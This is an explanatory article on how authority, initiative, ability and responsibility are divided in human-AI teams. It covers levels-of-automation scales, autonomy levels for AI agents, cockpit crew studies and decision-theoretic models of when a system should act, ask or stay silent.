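# Who leads and who decides: separating authority from initiative in human-AI teams

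## What is the difference between authority and initiative?

A human-AI team is a person and an AI system that work on the same task. Initiative means taking the next step in the joint work without waiting for an instruction, for instance by raising an issue, proposing a plan or starting an action. Authority is the recognised right to decide what the team does, whoever proposed it or carries it out. Everyday speech doesn't separate the two, since the person "in charge" usually has both. The difference starts to matter once the AI system can do part of a job better than the person who has to approve the result.

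Suppose a hospital's AI system reviews a patient's record overnight and, without being asked, drafts a treatment plan with a drug, a dose and a date for the next blood test. A doctor reads the draft in the morning, and the pharmacy dispenses nothing until she signs it. The system has taken the initiative, and the doctor has the authority. She has final authority if no other member of the team can reverse her decision. If she crosses out the drug and writes in another, she overrules the system, meaning that she replaces or blocks its choice after seeing it.

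Control means influencing a situation so that it develops as one prefers, which normally requires repeatedly perceiving what is happening, choosing an action and acting. A doctor who signs forty drafts unread keeps her authority but has very little control, a gap that economists describe as one between formal and real authority. Ability covers the skill, information, time and tools that someone needs to do a task or to judge it. A specialist with thirty seconds for each plan lacks the ability to review it, however much she knows. Responsibility falls on whoever must answer for the outcome. Software cannot answer for anything, so responsibility on the machine's side belongs to the people behind it. Commonly, the developers are answerable for the machine working as it should and the operator for using it properly, though the line between the two is seldom clear before something goes wrong.

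### Four combinations

Initiative and authority can each lie with the person or the machine, which gives four combinations, all common in everyday life. A traveller who types a phrase into a translation program and then decides whether to use the answer has both initiative and authority. When a navigation app offers a driver a quicker route mid-journey, the app takes the initiative, but the driver has authority because she can ignore the suggestion. The doctor with her overnight draft is in the same position. At a cash machine, the customer takes the initiative by starting the transaction, but the machine has authority because it can refuse and the customer cannot override it. A mail server that rejects a suspicious message before the addressee sees it has both initiative and authority.

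A bank set the cash machine's withdrawal limit and an administrator configured the mail server's filter, so each machine has authority only in the sense that people have arranged for its decision to stand.

Initiative also comes in degrees. One app warns of a traffic jam, another proposes a detour, and a third changes the route unless the driver objects within ten seconds. The driver has final authority over the route in all three cases, but the ten-second limit gives her much less opportunity to use it. In what engineers call a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the machine can take the next step. Engineers have also drawn up scales of automation, which range from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything.

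### Ability, authority and responsibility

In *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) set constraints on how much authority each party should have, tying it to ability and responsibility. The constraints come from a 2012 framework, which the group illustrated with highly automated cars.

That earlier framework distinguishes two kinds of authority. Control authority is permission to exercise a certain share of the control, as when a car steers and keeps its distance while the driver supervises. Change authority is permission to alter the shares. A machine can do nearly all of the work without permission to change its share. In the prototypes of HAVEit, a European research project on automated vehicles, the driver could choose between three modes, and in the highest the machine did most of the driving. But outside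 a few defined situations, such as an emergency or a drowsy driver, the machine could only suggest a change of mode and wait for the driver to make it.

In the hospital, too, someone has to decide whether plans for simple infections still need a signature, and that person has change authority over all such plans. If the system could make that decision itself, the doctor would have the final say only over the plans it left to her.

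The rule that connects the concepts is short. For any one party and any one task,

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability,

where each term stands for a portion of control: the portion the party must answer for, the portion it may exercise and the portion it can handle. If responsibility exceeds authority, someone has to answer for things she had no right to decide, which is unfair. If authority exceeds ability, someone decides things she cannot handle, which is unwise. Take a parent and a small child at a busy road. The child cannot judge the traffic, so she does not decide when to cross, and nobody blames her if the crossing goes wrong. In their later version Flemisch and colleagues add autonomy to the conditions: people have meaningful control over a situation, and others can fairly hold them to account for it, only if they have enough ability, authority and freedom to act.

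The inequalities set upper limits but no lower limits. The rule allows a system that picks better doses than any doctor in the building to have authority over doses, but it does not oblige anyone to grant that authority. A horse is stronger and faster than its rider and sometimes reacts to a danger before the rider notices it, yet people have held the reins for some five thousand years. A looser tendency does favor giving authority to the more able party. People who rate their own ability highly want authority to match, and onlookers tend to blame a party for harm it could have prevented. The rule alone does not show that the better performer ought to decide, so anyone arguing for that has to rely on this tendency or on a separate argument about outcomes.

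When the AI does the work better, the person does less of it, and her ability to do it or judge it may shrink. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) calls this a conundrum: as a system becomes more automated and its automation more reliable, its human overseers are less likely to be aware of critical information and able to take over when they must. If the doctor's authority stays the same while her ability falls, her authority exceeds her ability. If the hospital then reduces her authority but leaves her name on the form, her responsibility exceeds her authority instead. Flemisch and colleagues warn of people who must answer for a machine they lacked the ability to control, and use Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for this position.

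The HAVEit designers knowingly broke the rule. In an emergency that left the driver no time to react, the car took over, but the driver kept the right to take back control even though her ability to handle the situation had just dropped sharply. The designers accepted this mismatch because the liability rules and regulations of the time required that the driver always be able to override the machine.

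The framework counts a party's resources as part of its ability, so a doctor with an excellent AI system is, by definition, an excellent planner of treatments. This avoids the difficulty only while she agrees with the system. When she wants to overrule it, its skill no longer counts as hers, and her own judgement, with whatever other help she has, must be good enough to tell a bad draft from a good one. That often takes less skill than writing the better draft. A doctor who could not have calculated the dose may still notice that the system used the patient's weight from before a long illness.

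### The captain and the first officer

Airline crews offer a human precedent for separating authority from the work. The captain and first officer usually take turns flying. The flying pilot handles the controls, while the other runs checklists, calls out readings and challenges errors. The captain remains responsible for the final decisions no matter who is flying, and can take over at any time, normally with a fixed exchange of words so that both pilots know who is in control. Captains generally have more experience, but they are not always more capable in a given situation. Few people would conclude that a first officer who is better at crosswind landings should therefore command the flight.

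In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) came close to examining whether flights go better or worse when the person in command is also flying. Its report, *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers*, covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the Board had cited the crew's actions as a cause or a contributing factor. The captain was flying in 30 of them, or 81 per cent. Captains tend to be at the controls anyway in some circumstances, such as taxiing, bad weather or a takeover during the emergency, so the Board set aside the 22 accidents that involved any of these. The captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15.

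The 30 accidents with the captain flying and 7 with the first officer flying do not by themselves show that the first officer should do the flying, because the Board did not count who was flying on comparable flights that landed safely. It assumed from the custom of taking turns that captains fly about half of all flights. On that assumption, the accident rate is more than four times as high with the captain flying. Luck would also be a poor explanation, since it would put the captain at the controls in 13 or more of 15 accidents only about once in 270 tries. But if captains flew 80 per cent of the comparable flights, the two accident rates would be almost equal.

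Elsewhere in the same study, the Board looked for a base rate. The first officers in the accidents had a median of 419 hours in their position and aircraft type, which seems low, so the Board obtained the hours of 1,649 first officers who were flying for four airlines on a single day in 1993. The accident group was inexperienced compared with first officers at one major airline but ordinary compared with those at another. The Board had no such sample for who was flying, and it declined to draw any conclusion from that count.

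In 17 of the 37 accidents studied, the captain made a poor tactical decision, more often than not by failing to act, and the first officer did not challenge it. Investigators could not tell whether the first officers had missed the errors or had seen them and kept quiet. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter to the aviation regulator that summarises the study, offers possible reasons for both pilots' conduct. In a NASA simulator, captains took longer to decide to shut down a malfunctioning engine when they were also flying. A first officer may worry that the captain will take a challenge to a decision as a challenge to his authority.

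Subordinates may fail to speak up even when they are doing the work themselves. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites a 1994 crash at Charlotte, North Carolina, that killed 37 people. Shortly before the crash, the captain gave the first officer an incorrect order, and the first officer did not question it. We can't tell from these cases how much silence adds to the risk without comparing them with safe flights. But they illustrate how final authority can depend on someone else's initiative, because a captain can only weigh the objections he hears. An AI system in the first officer's role would need enough initiative to object and a captain willing to listen.

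### One task at a time

A captain's authority covers the whole flight, but with AI systems the question of authority tends to come up task by task, because their ability varies between tasks. The National Academies therefore define a level of automation as the amount of control or authority a system has for a given task or function, and add that the level can change over time for any function. A system's ability may also vary within a single task. The HAVEit car could do all the driving in normal conditions, but when its sensors degraded, the highest automation mode became unavailable and the driver had to choose between the two modes that required more of her.

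A treatment plan combines several tasks. The system may be better than the doctor at spotting drug interactions and setting the dose, about as good at choosing the drug, and worse at noticing that the patient dreads injections and will not give them to himself at home. Neither has much standing next to the patient on whether a few more months of life are worth the side effects. So even if ability is all that counts, the claim that the AI is better than the doctor does not settle who should decide, because it is true of only some parts of the plan and whoever signs the plan approves all of it. A hospital that assigned authority strictly by ability would give the dose to the software and the choice about side effects to the patient. Somebody would still have to decide which kind of question each new case raised, and whoever did so would have change authority over both.

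## What do levels of automation say about who is in charge?

Sheridan and Verplank proposed the best-known scale of automation, which has ten levels, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Sheridan recalls in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that most people at the time thought of a system as either automated or not, and that he and Verplank proposed the levels in response. The table gives the ten levels in the form that became standard after a restatement in 2000.

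| Level | What the computer does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The person |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The person |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The person |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The person |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The person |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The person if she objects in time, otherwise the computer |
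| 7 | Acts, then tells the person | The computer |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if she asks | The computer |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to | The computer |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The computer |

The computer offers suggestions from level 2 and a single suggestion from level 4. At level 5 it acts once the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes, like the navigation app that changes the route after ten seconds. From level 7 on, the person cannot stop an action before it happens. At level 7 the computer reports the action, so the person may still be able to undo it, but at level 9 the person may never learn of it. At level 10 the person can no longer intervene, and in the 1978 wording the computer also decides whether to do the job.

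Different steps up the scale change different things, so the level numbers don't measure a steady transfer of control. From level 1 to level 4, the computer proposes more, but the person still decides everything. At level 5, the computer also carries out the action if the person approves it. At level 6, it acts unless the person objects, so silence now counts as approval. At level 7, the computer gains authority over the individual action, and levels 8 and 9 reduce only what the person is told. A system can therefore move from level 2 to level 5 without gaining any authority, then gain a great deal between levels 5 and 7.

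Initiative is even harder to read off the scale. Suppose one hospital system drafts treatment plans overnight without being asked, and another drafts a plan only when the doctor presses a button. Both are at level 4 if they suggest one plan and leave the rest to her. The cash machine has no obvious level, because its refusals are final, as at the top of the scale, but it never suggests anything, which puts it near the bottom. The scale has no place for a machine with authority but no initiative, because the computer decides only at levels where it already makes the proposals.

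A prototype arm at MIT from the same period raises a similar difficulty, because no single level of automation describes it well. An operator could record the movements for taking a nut off a bolt and leave the computer to repeat them. The computer gave the nut a half turn, pulled, and measured the resistance to tell whether the nut was free or needed another turn. The operator could take back control at any time by pulling on the stick. The computer did all the physical work and decided when the nut was off, but a person had chosen the job, taught it to the computer and started it.

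### Four stages, each with its own level

In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed replacing a system's single automation rating with one for each of four stages of a task: information acquisition (gathering and filtering data), information analysis (working out what the data mean), decision selection (choosing what to do) and action implementation (doing it). Each stage can have a low or a high level of automation.

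For example, a patient in intensive care may receive insulin through a pump. Information acquisition is manual if a nurse draws blood and writes down the sugar level, and highly automated if a sensor measures it every few minutes and displays only abnormal readings. At the analysis stage, the nurse may judge the trend, or software may combine the readings with meals and earlier doses to predict that blood sugar will be dangerously low within an hour. At the decision stage, the software may list possible responses, recommend halving the insulin rate, or choose to halve it without consulting the nurse. Finally, either the nurse or the pump changes the setting.

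The four levels can vary independently. One ward could automate measurement and prediction almost completely but leave staff to choose the rate and operate the pump. Another could have nurses measure and interpret everything by hand, then let software pick the rate from a fixed protocol. A single number would hide the difference that matters most to a doctor who wants to know what she still decides.

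A user's authority depends mostly on the level of automation at the decision stage. A pump that changes its own rate on her order takes over some of her work but none of her authority. The earlier stages affect her authority less directly. For example, a display that leaves out most readings limits what she can base her decision on. The model does not record initiative, because the same prediction could appear on her phone unasked or wait until she looks for it.

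### Where the losses appear

Researchers can partly test whether it matters which stage the machine takes over. The National Academies draw on a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, which combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. In the meta-analysis, the degree rises when a system has a higher level of automation within a stage, helps at a later stage, or covers more stages. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by automation and by outcome, counting only statistically significant differences, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and −1 means they are opposite.

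| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people report it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

On average, more automation was associated with better results in normal operation and worse results when people suddenly had to do the task by hand. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller tree has farther to fall. The findings are less certain for workload and for situation awareness, which means knowing what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next. With more automation, workload fell in six experiments, rose in two and did not change in four, and the average effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Situation awareness fell in five experiments,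 rose in two and did not change in four.

The losses were concentrated at the boundary between information analysis and decision selection. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of that boundary, the correlation was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The second figure appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, judging by the values listed for each, and Onnasch and Manzey, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, had worked on both. The correlations also measure how consistently performance changed, not by how much. The location of the boundary is plausible but needs more experiments to support it.

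If it holds, it matters a good deal for separating authority from initiative, because a system can cross the line without gaining any authority. Software that recommends a new insulin rate and waits for the doctor's signature already supports decision selection. The doctor still decides, but she no longer works out the answer herself. The group's explanation is that actively choosing keeps people aware of the situation. Some of the loss of awareness would then come from letting the machine propose the action, even if a person approves every proposal. The slower loss of skill over months or years is a separate problem. The group advises keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a failed takeover would be serious. It found no middle level free of the risk.

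Having the person and the machine share a stage is also not always a good compromise. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports one of the 18 experiments, which used a simulated control task. Teams did worse when the person and the computer generated options jointly than when either generated them alone. This was also one of the two experiments in which situation awareness rose with automation, so the average hides differences between the experiments in what happens at the decision stage.

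Most of these experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex workplaces, have reservations about using such data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should develop design principles from observations of real settings. This is a reason not to use the correlations to forecast performance in a hospital or a control room, but it gives less reason to doubt the direction of the trade-off, which held in eight of the nine experiments that measured both kinds of performance.

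### What a level leaves out

A more basic objection is that levels of automation measure the wrong thing. *Coactive Design*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, distinguishes two meanings of autonomy: self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A robot that can cross an office unaided but waits for permission is self-sufficient but not very self-directed. The paper argues that scales of automation focus on how free the machine is, although the success of joint work depends more on how the parties rely on each other.

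They give the example of a pianist, who may play the same notes in a solo and in a duet but in the duet must also fit her playing to someone else's. Similarly, a machine built to work alone does not become a good partner just because someone lowers its level of automation. Each form of help requires something from both the person and the machine. A person can advise a robot on its route only if the navigation software accepts outside guidance, and she can time her own work around the robot's only if the robot reports its progress.

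Two dosing systems can have the same level of automation but differ in how easily a doctor can correct them. Both are at level 5, so they propose a dose and wait for approval. One displays the laboratory value behind the dose and recalculates when the doctor corrects the patient's weight, while the other accepts only a yes or a no. The doctor has the same formal authority over both, but if the second system's proposal is flawed, she must either accept it or work out the dose from scratch. Johnson and colleagues argue that designers should map such dependencies between doctor and machine before deciding what the machine should do by itself.

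The National Academies summarise the arguments of other critics, who say that scales of levels lack a scientific basis, treat the division of work as fixed, and assume that a machine can take a person's place in a task without otherwise changing the task. The Academies side with two defenders of the scales, David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who say that the levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and let researchers study systematically how automation affects people. A system's level can also change during the work, and designers have to decide how much to automate whether or not they use a scale.

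Even defenders of levels of automation disagree about how useful they are for design. Kaber has raised concerns about this use, and Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, answers that simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model can address some of them. Sheridan says he and Verplank never intended their scale as design guidance.

The case for a simple scale is stronger in regulation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house AI systems by risk, cites the engineering body SAE International's levels of driving automation as proof that a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice. At SAE level 2 the driver must supervise constantly, and at level 3 she may do something else until the car signals her to take over. A legislator can attach a duty to a distinction like that much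 more easily than to a detailed map of dependencies.

The critics are right that the level number is a poor guide to how well a team will work. But *Coactive Design* treats joint work as open to negotiation throughout, and negotiation does not settle what happens when the doctor and the software still disagree and the patient needs a dose now. Levels 5, 6 and 7 each settle this with a different rule. Designers need such a rule even after they have mapped every dependency.

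### Scales for AI agents

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser, have brought a new set of scales. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent can still run at the lowest level. They illustrate this by taking one agent, with a fixed model and tools, through all five levels with the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

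When the user is an operator, she plans the research and chooses the sources. The agent may suggest search terms without being asked, but it carries out nothing until she agrees. So even the lowest level allows the agent a little initiative.

Making the user a collaborator gives the agent more initiative but leaves authority with the user. The agent drafts a plan, she edits it, and they divide the work. In the example, the agent reads and summarises reports while she handles the hypotheses and the data analysis. She can change the agent's contributions directly or take over its part at any time.

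The step to consultant changes both initiative and authority. The agent now leads the planning and execution, and asks the user for her preferences as it works. She can pause it and request changes, but she may not be able to edit its output freely or take over. In the example, the agent revises its plan as she asks, so she still makes the final decision about the plan. However, she can use that authority only through the agent, and if it misunderstood her request, she could do little except ask again.

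When the user becomes an approver, the main change is in authority. The agent shows her its plan for information only, chooses the data and methods, and turns to her when it cannot continue, needs a password or reaches a consequential action. She can specify before the work starts which actions require her approval, and the agent decides the rest.

As an observer she loses that too. She can read a log of what the agent does and press an emergency off-switch, so she can stop the work but not redirect it.

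Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another AI system, so the user takes the first step at every level. Their five levels describe who leads after that request. The hospital system that starts a treatment plan overnight fits only if the hospital's standing instruction counts as the request. Still, by listing the controls a person keeps at each level, they show more clearly than Sheridan and Verplank did what she can do when she disagrees.

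The names of the levels can mislead because some scales name the AI's role and others name the user's. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, sets Feng and colleagues' scale beside an earlier one by Morris and colleagues (2023). In the earlier scale, level 2 is "AI as a consultant", and the AI takes a substantive role only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant at level 3, and the agent leads. A company that announces a "consultant-level" agent could mean either arrangement.

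Details also get lost when others adopt a scale. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* uses Feng and colleagues' levels but describes the lowest as an agent acting on command, which omits the agent's initiative in making unasked suggestions. It describes the highest as an agent the user can only monitor, which omits the off-switch, the user's last piece of authority. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) starts from four separate dimensions of authority and then combines them into five levels, each matched to a range on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. This makes systems easier to compare but again reduces authority to a single number.

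Feng and colleagues want an outside body to use their levels in certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its tools and environment. To find an agent's level, they propose running it on test tasks without help, then gradually adding user involvement until it reaches a set success rate. An agent that succeeds alone is at level 5. This test measures what Johnson and colleagues call self-sufficiency, whereas the levels describe how much freedom the designers have given the agent. An agent that never consults anyone and often gets things wrong is at level 5 by definition, yet it would fail the test for that level. A certifier would also have to check what the agent does when it needs help and nobody gives it.

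## When should a system act, ask or stay silent?

A level of automation defines what a system may do, but not when it should do it. Research on mixed-initiative systems addresses this timing, and it began with software for teaching.

Early teaching programs took students through passages, questions and expected answers that a teacher had entered in advance. In *AI in CAI*, Carbonell (1970) described SCHOLAR, a program that could converse about its subject, so both the student and the program could ask questions. In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, Jiang and Arkin (2015) credit him with the first known use of "mixed-initiative", which also appears in the title of his doctoral thesis, *Mixed-initiative man-computer instructional dialogues*. Researchers who later compared ways of teaching with SCHOLAR found that students learned more mainly because the tutor went over the material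 a second time in greater depth, and that their freedom to ask questions contributed little.

James Allen, who built planning systems at the University of Rochester, sorted mixed-initiative systems into levels in a 1999 essay for *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues. At the lowest level, unsolicited reporting, a system may volunteer information. At higher levels, it may open a side conversation to clarify or correct something, or take the lead on subtasks that the designers chose beforehand. At the highest level, the person and the system negotiate who leads while they solve the problem. *Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Systems for Collaborative Problem-Solving* (Ferguson and Allen, 2005) extended this to goals, which could come from either the person or the system. Even a system at Allen's highest level could still need a person's approval for everything it proposed.

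### Leading the task and leading the conversation

A student tells her adviser that she wants to take a course on language processing to meet a seminar requirement, and asks who teaches it. The adviser might only name the teacher. She might instead point out that the student cannot take the course because she has not taken the prerequisite, artificial intelligence. Or she might point this out and suggest that the student take distributed programming for the requirement and sit in on the language processing course.

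*Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* (Chu-Carroll and Brown, 1997) distinguishes dialogue initiative, the lead in what the parties are talking about, from task initiative, the lead in working out what they will do. In its example, a student asks an adviser for the name of a course's teacher. If the adviser only gives the name, she takes neither kind of initiative. If she points out that the student lacks a prerequisite, she takes the dialogue initiative, and if she also proposes another course, she takes the task initiative as well. Neither kind gives her authority, since the student still chooses which courses to take and the adviser may have no power to waive the prerequisite.

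Chu-Carroll and Brown labelled 1,042 turns from conversations in which a manager planned rail freight with a person playing a computer system. The manager led both the task and the conversation in 70 per cent of the turns. In another 26 per cent, the manager still led the task but the "system" led the conversation, typically to point out a problem with the plan. Models that tracked a single lead for both could not represent those turns properly.

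The distinction is harder to apply than the example suggests. Three people independently labelled about a tenth of the conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.69 for dialogue initiative and 0.57 for task initiative. By the usual standard, 0.57 is too low to support even tentative conclusions, though Chu-Carroll and Brown argue that the measure is unreliable when one answer is much more common than the other. The same imbalance inflates the accuracy of their model, which used cues such as a silence or the question "Any suggestions?" to predict who would lead in the next turn. It predicted task initiative correctly 99.1 per cent of the time, but the manager led the task in 96 per cent of turns. Its 87.8 per cent accuracy for dialogue initiative is more impressive, because the manager led the conversation in only 70 per cent of turns.

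Researchers also disagree about what "initiative" means. Jiang and Arkin quote three definitions that Cohen and colleagues set out in 1998: control over the flow of a conversation, use of the power to perform a task, and taking control of a conversation by presenting a goal. The hospital system that drafts treatment plans overnight has no conversational initiative, because nobody is talking to it, but it has plenty of initiative in performing its task.

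Jiang and Arkin add the condition that initiative is mixed only if each team member is authorised to seize it from the other. They complain that in many supposedly mixed-initiative systems the human can take over from the robot but not the reverse. Their definition therefore includes authority. A system that proposes everything and decides nothing would hardly qualify, although in that arrangement the system has the initiative and the human has the authority.

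### The threshold for acting

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) treats the system's next step as a decision made under uncertainty about what the user wants. Its test case was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook that analysed each email the user opened and offered to schedule any meeting it mentioned. Horvitz trained LookOut's text classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. For each new message, the classifier estimated the probability p that the user wanted to see the calendar or make an appointment. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in the details.

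If we leave out the option of asking for now, there are four possible outcomes, because LookOut either acts or does not, and the user either has the goal or does not. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, which measures how good that outcome is for the user. The values below are invented for illustration.

| | She wants an appointment (G) | She does not (¬G) |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut acts (A) | u(A,G) = 0.9 | u(A,¬G) = 0.5 |
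| LookOut does nothing (¬A) | u(¬A,G) = 0.4 | u(¬A,¬G) = 1.0 |

The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

acting: p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

doing nothing: p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

If she wants the appointment, acting gains B = u(A,G) − u(¬A,G) compared with doing nothing. If she does not, acting costs C = u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G). When B and C are both positive, acting is better if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means that p must exceed the threshold

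p* = C / (B + C).

Here B and C are both 0.5, so LookOut should act if p is above 0.5. At p = 0.7, acting is worth 0.78 and doing nothing 0.58. At p = 0.3, acting is worth 0.62 and doing nothing 0.82.

The rule also applies to a first officer who suspects that the captain has missed something, where p is the probability that he is right. If a justified challenge does 99 times as much good as a needless one does harm, he should speak up whenever p is above 1 per cent.

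### Adding a question

Asking is usually a milder choice than acting. It bothers a user who does not want the appointment less than an unwanted calendar window would, but it slightly delays a user who does. Suppose a question is worth 0.8 if she wants the appointment and 0.9 if she does not. The same calculation, applied to each pair of choices, gives two new thresholds:

asking beats doing nothing above p = (1.0 − 0.9) / [(1.0 − 0.9) + (0.8 − 0.4)] = 0.2

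acting beats asking above p = (0.9 − 0.5) / [(0.9 − 0.5) + (0.9 − 0.8)] = 0.8

LookOut should therefore stay silent below 0.2, ask between 0.2 and 0.8, and act above 0.8. The old threshold of 0.5 no longer matters, because at that point asking is worth 0.85, while acting and staying silent are each worth only 0.70. The calculation assumes that she answers. If she might not, the system also has to consider what is lost by waiting.

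The next table shows how the thresholds move when one thing changes at a time.

| Change from the example | Silent or act, if it cannot ask | Silent or ask | Ask or act |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| The service becomes better by 0.1, whether or not LookOut asks first | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Any unwanted interruption, by act or question, costs 0.1 more | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
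| Only questions cost 0.1 more, wanted or not | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| An unwanted action costs 0.2 less because it is easier to undo | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

If LookOut becomes better at filling in appointments, it should offer its help at a lower probability than before. The threshold for acting without asking stays at 0.80, because the user benefits just as much from the improvement when the system asks first and she says yes. That threshold would fall if asking first meant losing the improvement, for instance because the help came too late.

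Getting better at guessing what she wants leaves the thresholds where they are but moves p closer to 0 or 1, so fewer cases fall in the middle band. An AI system that plans treatments very well but has a poor idea of what the patient wants therefore still has reason to ask.

When interruptions do more harm, silence is better over a wider range of probabilities. Horvitz gives the example of a user absorbed in another task, for whom an unwanted action is worse than usual. If the user is in a hurry, the range may narrow, because failing to give needed help does more harm. If only questions become more disruptive, the middle band, where the system asks, shrinks from both ends. In the example, this band disappears once the utility of asking falls by 0.15, and LookOut then acts above a probability of 0.5 and stays silent below it.

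The timing of an offer also matters. Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on a message before opening the calendar themselves, and found that they spent longer on longer messages, up to a limit. LookOut used this pattern to delay its offers. If it could not identify a date, it displayed the most likely week instead of guessing a day. The paper describes these features but does not test whether people scheduled meetings faster or better with LookOut than without it.

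### Who may still overrule?

LookOut leaves the appointment on the screen for the user to edit and save, so she has final authority even when it acts without asking. The threshold formula determines whether the program or the user acts next, but it does not require that the user be able to reverse the program's action. Another program could use the same formula but send the invitation immediately, with no way to recall it. Its designers should assign a lower utility to unwanted actions, which would make the program act less often, but the user still could not overrule it when it did act.

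Authority still affects when a system should act. If the user can easily undo an action, a mistake does less harm and the system has more reason to act without asking, as the last row of the table shows. But her power to reverse mistakes justifies this initiative only if she finds out about them.

Someone also has to choose the utilities. LookOut came with defaults, but users could enter their own values or set the two thresholds directly, which gave them change authority over its initiative. A company that sells an assistant might prefer defaults that make it interrupt more often than users would like.

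### Experiments on the timing of help

Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, compared help on demand with help triggered by inactivity. They randomly assigned 66 people to three equal groups and gave them five puzzles in which the player slides vehicles aside to let a red car out. Each puzzle started with a budget of $3, which fell by one cent a second and by five cents for every move the computer made. Participants received their average remaining budget as a bonus.

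One group could press a button for help and choose how many moves the computer would make. A second group decided before each puzzle how many seconds of inactivity would trigger help and how many moves the computer would then make. The control group had no help. Both assisted groups could stop the computer while it was moving, so they differed in who took the initiative but had the same power to interrupt. The helper was a search algorithm that always found a shortest solution, not a language model.

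All three groups made similar progress. The assisted groups wasted fewer moves than the control group, but they paid for the help, and the timer group finished with slightly less money than the control group. In puzzles where people received help, the computer made an average of 24 moves with the button and 21 with the timer, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The timer group rated the help more highly, at 5.0 against 4.1 out of 7 for helpfulness and 4.8 against 3.8 for quality and sufficiency. Neither difference was statistically significant before any adjustment (p = 0.097 and 0.063, where p here means the probability of a difference at least this large if the timing had no effect). Both became significant when the researchers adjusted for how often people had used help, or for their progress, but not when they adjusted for the remaining budget. The way help arrives may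 affect both how often people use it and how much progress they make, so adjusting for either can distort the comparison. Confirming the preference for the timer would require a larger experiment.

The pauses offer firmer support for letting inactivity trigger help. In the button group, the typical pause before a request was longer than about 92 per cent of the same person's pauses between actions in that puzzle. Long pauses were therefore a useful sign that someone wanted help, and a system needs this kind of evidence to estimate Horvitz's p. People in this group asked for help after an average of 4.7 seconds, whereas set delays made the timer group wait 7.3 seconds.

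Eight of the 44 assisted participants doubted that the help was useful, and some called the moves random, although the algorithm was following a shortest route to the exit. People will struggle to use a stop button well if they can't tell a good move from a pointless one.

Luo and colleagues also summarise studies of proactive assistants in more ordinary work. Chen and colleagues found that a proactive coding assistant improved programmers' productivity and their experience of the work. In a study by Liu and colleagues, a peer-support chatbot that sometimes wrote first led to better stress management than one that only replied. Kuang and colleagues gave people evaluating a product's usability suggestions before, during or after a problem appeared, with a human partly standing in for the AI. As in the puzzle experiment, timing affected people's opinion of the help more clearly than their results.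 The evaluators preferred suggestions that came just after the problem, but the timing made no significant difference to the quality of their analysis.

### Proposing changes to the shared context

A chatbot bases each reply on its context, which includes the earlier conversation, so abandoned ideas and side questions can distort later answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-Initiative Context*, built Contextify, a system in which both the user and the AI can propose changes to the context. The user can edit or exclude any message and move a side topic to a separate branch. The AI can suggest opening a branch, returning to the main thread or saving a way of working for reuse, but its suggestions take effect only if the user approves them.

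Six people each spent 15 minutes designing a product with ChatGPT and 15 minutes designing another with Contextify, in varying order, and then gave an interview. The study was too small and exploratory to show whether Contextify improves the work, and Li and colleagues do not claim that it does. The interviews do suggest how the AI's initiative helped. One participant said she often forgot to open a branch unless prompted, and another said a prompt would make him do it much more often. They were free to reorganise the conversation either way, but were more likely to do so when the software suggested it.

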